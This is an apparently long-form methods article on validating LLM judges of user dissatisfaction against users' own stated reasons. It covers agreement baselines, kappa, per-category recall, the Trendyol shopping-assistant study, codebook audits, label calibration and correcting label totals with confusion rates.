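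The researchers next took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better version or call a tie without seeing the feedback. On the planted errors, it picked the fixed version 55% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 81% for the smaller model's. In the real conversations, it did so 34% and 54% of the time, respectively. Another test suggested that models have trouble judging the same problems they have trouble fixing.

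The title overstates the result for planted errors, since the larger model fixed most of them unaided. The figures for real conversations are also uncertain, because the automatic check of whether a revision solved the problem agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 on the planted errors). But the study's task is probably easier than evaluating satisfaction. Before testing, the researchers removed about half of the real feedback because a model judged that it would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards says that it should be vegan, which an evaluator could not infer from the request and the recipe alone.

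### How far to trust a stated reason

Users can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that they offer plausible theories when asked to explain them. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson also reported that observers tended to give the same explanations as participants. If this were true of chat users, asking them for their reasons would have little advantage over asking an outsider.

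Several psychologists thought the conclusion went too far. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that in some of the experiments, each participant saw only one version of the situation and so had no chance to notice the influence they were expected to report. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately on what they were attending to, especially at the time or just afterwards, but are less reliable when they explain a past judgment. Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the stocking example, suggesting that position may have mattered only because it affected the order in which shoppers examined the pairs. If so, a shopper who credited the quality of the last pair could have been correctly describing the final step of the decision.

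Explaining a choice of stockings also differs from explaining many complaints about an assistant. The shoppers had no private information that would explain their choice, but the Lyon traveller knows what they can afford and how they intend to travel. Even if people cannot observe their own mental processes, they know facts about their needs that an outsider may lack. Chu and colleagues' results fit this, because the outsiders mostly missed complaints that the users could explain.

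Research on *choice blindness* raises a different worry, that people sometimes explain choices they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they gave reasons for choosing the rejected face, sometimes pointing to features that only that face had.

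*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeats the experiment with people comparing AI responses. Of 50 annotators, 39 missed all four swaps, and their explanations for the swapped choices were as long as the genuine ones and written as quickly. Some of those explanations fit the response they had originally preferred, so not all were invented. The annotators were judging unfamiliar text for someone else, and a user with a trip to plan might notice more. But earlier studies also found the effect with personal attitudes, so having a stake in the answer may not fully protect against it. One practical lesson is to check that the form displays the right response next to each score, because many users will explain the wrong one anyway.

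A stated reason is direct evidence of what a user will complain about when asked, and good evidence of needs and preferences that the conversation may not reveal. But it is only a hypothesis about what caused the low score. An evaluator's agreement does not add much support, because the user and the evaluator may both be relying on the same common-sense idea of what makes a travel plan bad.

### Asking the same people twice

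Some users would give a different reason if asked again, so no evaluator can match their reasons consistently. A team can find out how much this matters by asking a sample of users the same questions about the same responses a second time.

Suppose that each time a user is asked about a certain response, they have an 80% chance of choosing "insufficient detail" and a 20% chance of choosing "failure to satisfy the requirement". Two independent answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An evaluator that always gave "insufficient detail" would match 80% of the answers, which is the best possible agreement and is higher than the repeat rate. More generally, if a user's answers are independent and users repeat themselves at a rate *R*, the best possible agreement lies between *R* and √*R*, which here is between 68% and 82%. An evaluator that matched users' reasons 65% of the time would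 be doing well if users repeated themselves 68% of the time, but poorly if they repeated themselves 95% of the time.

The two answers will not be fully independent, because people remember what they said. Waiting a week or two, hiding the first answers and shuffling the options all help. If the wait is too long, though, the answer may change because the user's view has changed. The traveller, for example, may have booked another hotel by then and stopped caring about the price. With 200 responses from different users, a repeat rate of 68% would have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The margin would usually be wider if the 200 included several responses from each user. Users may also repeat a reason that is wrong, as the shoppers might have done by praising the quality of the stockings every time.

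## Comparing reason labels with users' choices

A team that has collected users' reasons can compare them with the evaluator's labels turn by turn in a spreadsheet. The main risk is that a single agreement percentage can overstate the performance of an evaluator that gives nearly every turn the same label, so the result needs a baseline and a breakdown by category.

### Choosing the turns

The evaluator must choose from the same list of reasons as the users, and it should receive only the input it would get in normal use. The comparison then covers the turns that both the users and the evaluator marked as dissatisfied, since only those have a reason from each.

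Suppose users disliked 320 turns and the evaluator labelled 120 of them "satisfied", leaving 200 with reasons to compare. If the evaluator's reason matched the user's on 118 of those 200, the match rate is 59%. The rate across all 320 disliked turns is only 37%, so the team should report the 120 missed turns next to the 59%.

An evaluator may also overlook some kinds of complaint more than others, and splitting the missed turns by stated reason will show this. Suppose it correctly labelled 14 of the 40 "unusable" complaints in the comparison. If the missed turns contained another 60, it correctly labelled 14 of all 100.

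False alarms, where the evaluator gave a reason for dissatisfaction but the user was satisfied, need to be counted separately. Satisfied users usually state no reason to check the evaluator's label against, but any tally of the evaluator's output still includes those labels.

For an evaluator with calibrated scores, like the one Wang and colleagues built, a team should select turns by the label, not the final score. If users ticked several reasons, the main comparison should use the one they said mattered most. The team can also report how often the label matched any ticked reason, but this measure is lenient because an evaluator can score well by always giving a reason that many users tick as an afterthought.

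### A worked example

This invented confusion matrix sorts the 200 turns, with a row for each reason users stated and a column for each label the evaluator assigned.

| User's stated reason | Labelled "detail" | Labelled "requirement" | Labelled "unusable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 72 | 6 | 2 | 80 |
| Requirement | 44 | 32 | 4 | 80 |
| Unusable | 22 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 138 | 42 | 20 | 200 |

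The evaluator's label matched the user's on the 72 + 32 + 14 = 118 turns on the diagonal, an exact agreement of 59%. On 66 of the other 82 turns, the evaluator's label was lack of detail when the user had given a different reason.

The evaluator's 59% agreement is 19 points higher than the 40% it would get by always naming the most common reason, without reading the responses. Reports should include this baseline with every agreement figure because it can be hard to beat. The judges in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* failed to beat theirs, which was two thirds because the researchers paired each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked.

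Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, also allows for the evaluator's own habits. It asks how often the two would agree if the evaluator handed out its labels at random but in the same proportions. Users chose "detail" on 40% of turns and the evaluator on 69%, so they would coincide on that reason for 0.40 × 0.69 = 27.6% of turns. Adding 0.40 × 0.21 for "requirement" and 0.20 × 0.10 for "unusable" gives a chance agreement of 38%. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the chance agreement, the formula is

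κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.59 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.34.

The evaluator thus covered about a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. An evaluator that always gives the same label has a kappa of exactly 0, however often it happens to be right. (The weighted kappa used for satisfaction scores doesn't apply here, because reasons have no order.)

The remaining measures describe each category separately. Recall is the share of turns with a given stated reason that received the matching label. Precision is the share of turns with a given label where the user stated the matching reason. The ratio divides the share the evaluator assigned to a category by the share users assigned to it.

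| Reason | Users' share | Evaluator's share | Ratio | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 40% | 69% | 1.7 | 90% | 52% |
| Requirement | 40% | 21% | 0.5 | 40% | 76% |
| Unusable | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 35% | 70% |

The 90% recall for "detail" is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because an evaluator that never used another label would have 100%. Users wanted more detail on 40% of turns overall, and on only 52% of the turns that the evaluator labeled "detail". The labels it uses sparingly are more informative. Users chose "requirement" on 32 of the 42 turns where the evaluator did, so someone fixing individual responses could reasonably start with those turns. The evaluator assigns "detail" 1.7 times as often as users do, so a tally of its labels would need correcting before anyone treated it as a count of complaints.

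### When most users have the same complaint

Several of these figures depend on the mix of user complaints as much as on the evaluator. Suppose the team uses the same evaluator on another product, where 160 of 200 complaints are about detail, 20 are about requirements and 20 are about unusable answers. If the evaluator labels each kind of complaint at the same rates as before, it matches users on 159 turns, or 79.5%. The precision of "detail" rises to 87%, and its ratio falls to 1.04. The evaluator now looks accurate and no longer seems to overuse "detail", although its behaviour hasn't changed. Always answering "detail" would match users on 80% of turns, slightly more than the evaluator does.

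Recall is the same for both products, which is an argument for giving it more weight. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by their average recall across categories. In the paper's example, 8.3% of responses violated a safety rule. A judge that found 57% of the violations had higher plain accuracy than one that found 76%, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses. The evaluator in the worked example has an average recall of 55% on either product, compared with 33% for always naming one reason.

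Collot and colleagues also object to kappa, arguing that it measures consistency between two sources of labels and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answer is known. Their objection partly applies to users' reasons, because the user's choice is the reference against which the evaluator's label is judged. But the reference isn't entirely fixed, since some users would choose a different reason if asked again.

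Their other complaint is that kappa can fall towards zero when one category is rare, even if the judge handles that category well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for a similar reason, since most items in its validation sets had the same label. In one set, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. If one of two annotators had given all 50 items the same label, kappa would have been 0 despite 98% agreement.

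For reason labels, though, a kappa of 0 is fair for an evaluator that always gives the same label, because that label carries no information about the individual user. Alternatives to kappa can score such an evaluator too highly. Gwet's AC1, which *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports instead, is more stable when one category dominates, but on the second product an evaluator that always answered "detail" would have an AC1 of 0.78. That evaluator would have a kappa of 0. The real evaluator would have a kappa of 0.36, close to its kappa on the first product. It seems best to report kappa with the recall of every category, because an evaluator that favours one label and one that doesn't could both have an average recall of 55%.

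*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency when one class dominates. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend kappa or a similar measure as the main figure. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of responses, and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51.

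Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between the 85% raw agreement and the kappa of 0.48 that Norman and colleagues cite. They describe the data as evenly divided among three verdicts, which would give a kappa of 0.78 at 85% agreement. They left ties out of the raw agreement but presumably included them in kappa. Their advice is still sound, but a team that follows it should calculate both figures on the same turns.

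Researchers dispute what value of kappa is good enough (James, 2026). A kappa of 0.34 is "fair" on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and "poor" on a later one by Fleiss. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements. It is more useful to compare the 59% agreement with the highest agreement that users' own consistency allows. If that maximum were well below 100%, 59% would look better.

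The confidence intervals are wide even with 200 turns. If the turns come from different users, the 95% interval is about 0.23 to 0.45 for kappa and about 22% to 50% for the recall of "unusable", which is based on 40 turns. A team can narrow the recall interval for a rare reason by collecting more turns with that reason. Recall will still be valid, but agreement, kappa, precision and the ratios will describe the artificial mix unless the team reweights the turns to their natural proportions.

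### Shopping-assistant judges that preferred "misleading"

The largest published comparison of reasons comes from the retailer Trendyol, whose assistant answers shoppers' product questions using similar questions that sellers have already answered. In *Whom to Trust?*, Türkmen and Keleş (2026) analysed about 150,000 of these interactions. Shoppers gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and dissatisfied ones could choose one of four reasons: irrelevant, insufficient or incomplete, unclear, and misleading or incorrect.

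Four language models then judged the same kind of interaction. Each received the question, the assistant's answer, the earlier questions and answers the assistant had retrieved, the assistant's instructions, and ten worked examples. It had to decide whether the user was satisfied and, if not, pick one of the same four reasons.

The judges were poor at recognising dissatisfaction. Users were satisfied with 77.2% of answers. The judges matched their verdicts between 64.5% of the time (GPT-4o) and 75.0% (Claude 4 Sonnet), with kappas of 0.15 to 0.27. All four would have done better by answering "satisfied" every time. The published percentages also imply that the judges missed between 51% and 66% of the dissatisfied users, and that more than half of the answers they flagged were ones the user had liked. (The confidence intervals suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet judged only about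 10,000 interactions each, which is still ample for these estimates.)

Their reasons for dissatisfaction differed even more from users' reasons:

| Source of the reasons | Insufficient or incomplete | Misleading or incorrect | Unclear | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 62.3% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 62.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 52.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 52.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
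| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.1% | 39.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

About one in seven users complained of a misleading answer, but the judges gave this reason in 39% to 62% of the cases they flagged. They almost never chose "unclear", although nearly one in six users did. A product team relying on the judges would have worked on factual errors and concluded that its assistant had no problem with clarity.

Türkmen and Keleş attribute the difference to the judges being able to compare each reply with the retrieved questions and answers. Shoppers couldn't see the retrieved text, so they had no easy way of knowing when a reply contradicted it. If this explanation is right, many of the judges' labels may have described real errors that shoppers never noticed.

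The judges' instructions probably also contributed. Judges had to check whether the answer used only the retrieved information and penalise "hallucinations or unsupported additions". A shopper has no reason to apply that standard, and may be pleased with an unsupported answer that turns out to be right. The prompt also specified that the assistant should reply "I am sorry, I do not know" when the retrieved material was inadequate. A shopper might well call that reply incomplete, but a judge following the prompt should approve of it.

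Some of the other results fit both explanations. When the retrieved material had little to do with the question, 61% of users were satisfied, but the judges predicted that only 35% to 53% would be. The judges could detect that the evidence was weak, and they were instructed to penalize any answer that went beyond it.

The results for commands, such as a request to send the red version of a product, suggest more specifically that the prompt affected the judges' predictions. In it, the researchers told the judges to reward the assistant for declining these commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet predicted satisfaction with 88% of the responses to commands, while 74% of users were satisfied. But GPT-4o had the same instruction and predicted 64%, so the prompt doesn't explain everything. To separate the two causes, the researchers could run the judges once without the retrieved material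 and once with it but without the instruction about unsupported claims.

The Qwen3-8B evaluator overused "insufficient detail", a label broad enough to fit almost any disappointing answer. The Trendyol judges used the equivalent broad category less than users did, and preferred a category for a specific fault. LLM evaluators therefore don't all favour generic reasons, and a team can't assume that it knows which category its own evaluator will overuse.

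Türkmen and Keleş suggest letting several judges vote, so that their individual biases cancel out, and combining the result with direct feedback from users. The feedback is more promising than the voting, which is unlikely to improve the reason labels because all four judges were biased in the same direction.

### What the totals leave out

In the Trendyol table, the users' row covers answers that users disliked, while each judge's row covers answers that the judge flagged. These sets overlap little. GPT-4o flagged 35% of all interactions and users disliked 23%, but only about 11% were in both groups. Roughly two thirds of GPT-4o's reasons concern answers that the user was happy with. For the answers in both groups, the published totals are consistent with GPT-4o having chosen "misleading" every time or never.

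The users' row is also incomplete, because giving a reason was optional and users who gave one may have had different complaints from those who didn't. The table is good evidence that the judges' labels would misrepresent what users complain about, but it doesn't show whether a judge and a user gave the same reason for the same answer. The researchers could probably check this with data they already have. GPT-4o and the users were both dissatisfied with roughly 17,000 answers, and a confusion matrix for those with a stated reason would show how often the two reasons matched.

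Claude 4 Sonnet's row shows why this matters. It gave "insufficient or incomplete" in 59.1% of cases and users did in 62.3%, which looks like close agreement. But similar totals are possible even if an evaluator is wrong about every user. Suppose that five users complain about detail and five about an unmet requirement:

| User's stated reason | Labelled "detail" | Labelled "requirement" |
|---|---|---|
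| Detail | 0 | 5 |
| Requirement | 5 | 0 |

The users and the evaluator both chose each of the two reason labels five times, so both ratios are exactly 1. However, they chose different labels in every case, so agreement is 0% and kappa is −1.

A milder version of this occurs in real data. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares how an LLM judge and a person sorted 521 fields from bibliography entries into three categories. The judge put 98 fields in one category and the person put 97 there, but only 69 fields were in both sets. In another category, the judge's total was visibly too high, at 158 to the person's 112. Overall, they agreed on 80.4% of the fields, with a kappa of 0.67.

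The researchers published the full matrix and also looked at each type of field separately. Much of the disagreement came from two of the nine types, and kappa rose to 0.84 without them. A satisfaction evaluator's errors could be concentrated in a similar way. For instance, it might wrongly blame a lack of detail mainly in travel plans. A separate matrix for each kind of task would help show this if there are enough turns.

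A confusion matrix also shows how much of the disagreement arises because the evaluator and users choose each label a different number of times. *Death to Kappa* (Pontius and Millones, 2011) proposes separating this from disagreement over which items get which label. In the 200-turn example, an evaluator that used "detail" 138 times, "requirement" 42 times and "unusable" 20 times could match users on at most 142 turns (71%). The difference in totals therefore accounts for 29 of the 41 percentage points of disagreement. The other 12 come from labels placed on the wrong turns, and correcting the totals would not remove them.

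## Why an evaluator over-uses one category, and how to correct the totals

In the 200-turn example, the evaluator labelled 138 turns "detail", but users had chosen that reason for only 80. A team that finds a surplus like this can find the cause and fix the evaluator, or only correct the totals. Fixing the evaluator is better when possible, because it also improves the labels on individual turns.

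To test a possible cause, the team changes one thing in the evaluator's prompt, reruns it on the same turns, and sees whether the share of "detail" labels moves from 69% towards the users' 40%. The evaluator's labels should also match the users' more often, since assigning labels at random would bring the totals closer too. The team should first run the unchanged prompt twice to see how much the labels vary between runs. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their evaluator at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the output.

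### A complaint that fits almost any response

Almost any travel plan could include more about trains, prices or opening hours, so an evaluator looking for a flaw can always find a lack of detail. A simple check is to give the evaluator responses that users scored 5 and ask whether each reason on the list applies. If it labels most of them as lacking detail, the label describes responses in general, including those users liked.

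Another test is to have the evaluator list several reasons in order of importance. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a mental health paper, offers a model. One of its prompts allowed any number of labels, and another asked for the dominant label plus an optional second. In the 200-turn example, the evaluator labeled 66 turns "detail" when the user had a different complaint. If the user's reason usually comes second on those turns, the evaluator detected the complaint but ranked it too low, and clearer instructions about what counts as the main reason may help. If the user's reason isn't listed, the evaluator probably didn't detect it.

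A harsher version of the same test is to remove "detail" from the list, so that the evaluator has to assign the 66 turns to other categories. If it assigns most of them to the reason the user gave, it had been choosing "detail" over better answers. If it spreads them across several categories or chooses "other", it had no better answer to give. "Detail" should go back on the list afterwards, because 80 users did want more detail.

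An evaluator may also choose a safe complaint because it can't see the real one. To check this, the team can add the user's written complaint to the prompt. Given "€520, I said 400", an evaluator that understands the categories should choose "requirement". If it does, its difficulty is inferring the complaint from the conversation, and rewording the labels won't help much. If it still chooses "detail", the labels or instructions are probably at fault. The Trendyol judges may have had the reverse problem, because they saw evidence that shoppers couldn't. A team can test for this by withholding that evidence.

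### Fallback options

Some prompts give the evaluator a default answer to use when it is unsure. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They told the models to answer "other", "neutral" or "no" when a comment was unclear. People labelled 500 of the comments by the same criteria. The researchers then calculated a bias ratio by dividing the number of times the models used a label by the number of times people did.

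| Label | Times people used it | Average ratio | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other (topic) | 291 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Neutral | 316 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 0.55 |
| Hateful | 46 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Pramanik and colleagues attribute the overuse to the prompt's instructions. This is plausible, especially as the prompt also asked for neutral labels "where appropriate", but they never ran the models without the rule about unclear comments, which would show how much the rule contributed. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Claude had the same instructions and used "other" and "neutral" much less than people did.

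Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed the problem. When asked about sarcasm, they agreed on "no" for about 96% of comments, but this was no more agreement than chance would produce, given how rarely any of them answered "yes".

Wang and colleagues' evaluator had no rule for unclear cases, so it may have used "insufficient detail" as an unofficial fallback even though "other" was on the list. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) offers a precedent for an evaluator avoiding the official fallback. In that study, GPT-4.1 checked company reports against accounting rules. In 47% of the cases where the consensus among models was that a rule did not apply, GPT-4.1 said that the company had broken it. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not involve reasons for dissatisfaction.

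### Unclear rules

If two definitions overlap, an evaluator can follow them faithfully and still overuse one label. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) proposes a way to separate this problem from a model's own mistakes by auditing the codebook, the document that defines each category for annotators. The two codebooks in the study cover political violence in Pakistan and politicians' statements about European summits, not user dissatisfaction, but the procedure is easy to apply there too.

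The audit starts by comparing each category's precision with its recall. When recall is clearly higher, the model is over-predicting the category. This is equivalent to the ratio used for the 200-turn example, since recall divided by precision gives the same number (0.90/0.52 = 1.7 for "detail"). Tai and Li investigate the category with the largest gap if its 95% interval excludes zero, along with any category whose F1 score is clearly the lowest. A confusion matrix shows where the errors come from, and a researcher reads five to ten of the affected texts with the codebook at hand. The researcher then chooses between four explanations:

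- The rules clearly support the human label, so the model made an error.
- The rules clearly support the model's label, or people labelled similar texts differently, so the human labels need another look.
- The rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, so the codebook needs rewriting.
- Only a new rule could settle the matter, so an expert has to decide what the category should mean.

Tai and Li rewrite a definition only if the same fault in the codebook explains most of the texts they read. In Wang and colleagues' evaluator, the fault would be easy to find because the prompt doesn't define the labels. The overlap between Wang and colleagues' rating scale and "insufficient detail" would instead be a problem with the human labels.

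Llama 3.3 70B used the European codebook to classify politicians' statements as claiming credit, sharing it, shifting blame or merely describing events. It labelled 70 of 172 statements "descriptive" when only 50 were. The researchers traced the surplus to two conflicting passages in the codebook. One classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but under the other, politicians could claim credit for future actions. They added two sentences explaining that such statements are descriptive only if they credit nobody in particular.

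They then tested the revision on 321 new statements. The published precision and recall imply that the ratio for "descriptive" fell from about 1.15 to 0.95, so the surplus disappeared. Accuracy improved less. The average F1 score across the four categories rose from 0.65 to 0.68, and the interval for that gain only just reaches zero. The gain was larger for shared credit, which rose from 0.59 to 0.65.

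When Tai and Li repeatedly cut the original sample to 20 statements per category, Llama still over-predicted "descriptive" in all 200 of the smaller samples. A pilot with 20 user reasons per category might therefore be enough to reveal a surplus as large as the one in the 200-turn example, but not to measure it precisely.

The audit also helps keep a team from rewriting definitions merely to raise the score. Using the codebook on Pakistan, Llama found fewer than half of the government attacks on civilians. But people had given different labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts, so the researchers left the definition alone. A revision may suit only one model. One revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 score for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average by 0.035. A team should therefore test new definitions on the evaluator it plans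 to use.

### Names, order and examples

Clear definitions help only if the evaluator uses them. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models codebooks that paired every definition with a different label from its original one. Across three sets of political texts, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions 3% to 13% of the time and gave the originally correct label 21% to 56% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definitions for about a quarter of texts in two sets and for none in the third. These are older models, and few codebooks contradict their own label names this completely. Tai and Li's revisions, which sharpened definitions without contradicting the names, had an effect. It still seems wise to choose names that are clear without a definition, such as "ignored something the user asked for" instead of "failure to satisfy the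 requirement".

To test whether a category's name leads an evaluator to choose it, Tai and Li replaced all the names with codes such as L001 and left the definitions unchanged. The F1 score for "other" in the codebook on Pakistan fell from 0.40 to 0.24, so the name had been helping. This test won't work on a prompt without definitions, because the codes would mean nothing.

Examples in the prompt can matter more than definitions. Mishra and colleagues kept the example texts the same but changed their labels, and the models' answers moved towards the new labels. F1 scores were 0.11 to 0.40 higher when the examples matched the reassigned definitions than when they contradicted them. A team that rewrites its definitions should therefore relabel its examples too. Wang and colleagues' prompt had no worked examples, but the user memory may have had a similar effect. If someone often complained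 that recipes lacked detail, the memory could push the evaluator towards "insufficient detail" when it judges gift ideas for that person. Rebuilding the memories without users' past reasons would test this.

A team can easily test whether the order of the options affects the answers by shuffling them for each turn. It can also run the list forwards and backwards and convert the answers back to the original labels, as *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) does. In *Maya a1* (2026), 25.8% of a model's answers changed when only the order of the options did, and further training with shuffled options reduced this to 7.2%. That was a specialised decision model, so the figures may not apply to LLM evaluators. A preference for the first or last option wouldn't explain the lean towards "insufficient detail" that Wang and colleagues found, because that option was fourth of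 six in the prompt.

A model may also be biased toward some labels before it reads any text. *RBCorr* (2026) describes a remedy called contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. The researcher replaces the text to be classified with a input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and records the probability the model gives each label. Dividing the probabilities for a real text by these baseline values removes the bias. Suppose an evaluator gives "detail" 60%, "requirement" 25% and "unusable" 15% when there is nothing to judge, and 50%, 35% and 15% for a real response. Dividing gives 0.83, 1.4 and 1.0, so the label changes from "detail" to "requirement".

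Later methods changed how the baseline is measured. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one method that uses random words from the same subject area and another, batch calibration, that uses the model's average prediction over a batch of real texts. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also adjusts for label length, after finding that it leads models to favour some labels. *TriCalRAG* (2026) uses contextual and batch calibration only as a diagnosis, to check whether label bias explains a model's lopsided predictions.

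An empty response is a very bad answer, so it isn't a neutral input for contextual calibration of a satisfaction evaluator. "Unusable" would be a sensible label for it, so an evaluator that labels it "insufficient detail" is showing a bias toward that label. To measure a baseline, the team should blank out the request as well as the response, and state in the prompt that the user was dissatisfied so that the evaluator has to choose a reason. Batch calibration treats a lopsided average as bias, so on a product where 80% of complaints really are about detail, it would push the evaluator's labels away from the correct one. All of these methods also need the model's label probabilities, which a team using a commercial model may not be able to get.

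### Solving for the users' shares

If the surplus remains after these fixes, a team can still correct the totals. Rogan and Gladen used the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for LLM evaluators and extends it to more than two categories. The method relies on the fact that the share of turns that receive a label equals the share of users with each complaint multiplied by the rate at which that complaint receives the label, summed over all complaints.

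The rates come from the rows of the 200-turn matrix. For instance, the evaluator labeled 90% of "detail" complaints as "detail", but also 55% of "requirement" complaints and 55% of "unusable" complaints.

Suppose that the next month users score responses but give no reasons. The evaluator assigns a reason to 400 of the turns they disliked, choosing "detail" for 262, "requirement" for 97 and "unusable" for 41. These shares look much like the previous month's. If *d*, *r* and *u* are the unknown shares of users with each complaint, then

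0.90*d* + 0.55*r* + 0.55*u* = 0.655 (labelled "detail")

0.075*d* + 0.40*r* + 0.10*u* = 0.2425 (labelled "requirement")

0.025*d* + 0.05*r* + 0.35*u* = 0.1025 (labelled "unusable").

Because the three shares add to 1, the first equation simplifies to 0.55 + 0.35*d* = 0.655, which gives *d* = 0.30. Substituting *u* = 0.70 − *r* into the second equation gives *r* = 0.50, so *u* = 0.20. With more categories, a computer can solve the equations by inverting the matrix of rates.

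| Reason | Users, first month | Labels, first month | Labels, new month | Corrected, new month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 40% | 69% | 65.5% | 30% | 7% to 53% |
| Requirement | 40% | 21% | 24.3% | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Unusable | 20% | 10% | 10.3% | 20% | 4% to 36% |

The best estimate is that unmet requirements are now the leading complaint, though "detail" is still by far the evaluator's most common label. The labels understate the change because the share of "detail" labels falls by only 3.5 points when the share of users who want detail falls by 10. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which used a model to classify speakers at city council meetings, reports a similar effect. Correcting for the model's errors increased the differences in its main comparisons.

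Correcting the totals with precision misses most of the change in the mix of complaints, because precision, unlike the confusion rates, depends on that mix. In the first month, 52% of "detail" labels went to users who wanted detail, 32% to users with an unmet requirement, and 16% to users who found the response unusable. Dividing the new "detail" labels in these proportions, and the other two labels in theirs, gives estimated shares of 39%, 41% and 20%. In simulations for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the average error of the two-category correction stayed below 0.007 as the true shares shifted.

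The intervals are wide because the confusion rates are estimated from only 200 turns. Lee and colleagues provide an interval for two categories that includes this uncertainty. For "detail" against the other two reasons combined, it runs from 6% to 53%, compared with 17% to 43% if the uncertainty in the rates is ignored. The table extends the same kind of approximation to three categories. There, the 20-point lead of "requirement" over "detail" has an interval from −23 to 63 points, so the new ranking is only a reasonable guess. Excluding zero from the interval would take about five times as many turns in both months.

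If the team picked 25 of the new month's 400 turns at random and asked the users for their reasons, the answers alone would give estimates about as precise as the corrected ones. In a similar comparison, Lee and colleagues find that an evaluator that is equally accurate on both of two categories must be right at least 85% of the time before correcting its labels can work better than collecting the same number of human judgments on the new data. None of the seven models they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set. The correction is most useful when a team can reuse one set of reasons for many months or can't contact the new users at all.

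### Limits of the correction

The correction adjusts the totals but leaves individual labels unchanged. In the new month, it implies that only 108 of the 262 "detail" labels belong to users who wanted more detail, but it doesn't show which ones. Someone choosing which responses to fix would still have to read the conversations.

The corrected totals become unstable when the evaluator barely distinguishes between complaints. In the example, the evaluator uses "detail" for 90% of the complaints about detail and 55% of the others. The calculation divides by the difference, 0.35, which almost triples any error in the label shares. If only 210 of the 400 labels had been "detail", the estimated share of users wanting detail would have been −7%.

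Rare categories cause a similar problem because their confusion rates are estimated from very few turns. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the two-category correction to film recommendations with only three human labels in one category, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories. Another option is a partial correction. *VA-Calibration* (2026), a program that applies the same method to causes of death, can move the estimated confusion rates towards those of an error-free classifier, which leaves some bias but makes the results more stable.

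Even with enough data, the correction doesn't improve the estimate for every category. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations, using 200 more to estimate the confusion rates. The true number of "weak accepts" was 250, and the correction improved the estimate from 312 to 265. The true number of "weak rejects" was 300, and the correction moved the estimate from 322 to 280, which was hardly any closer.

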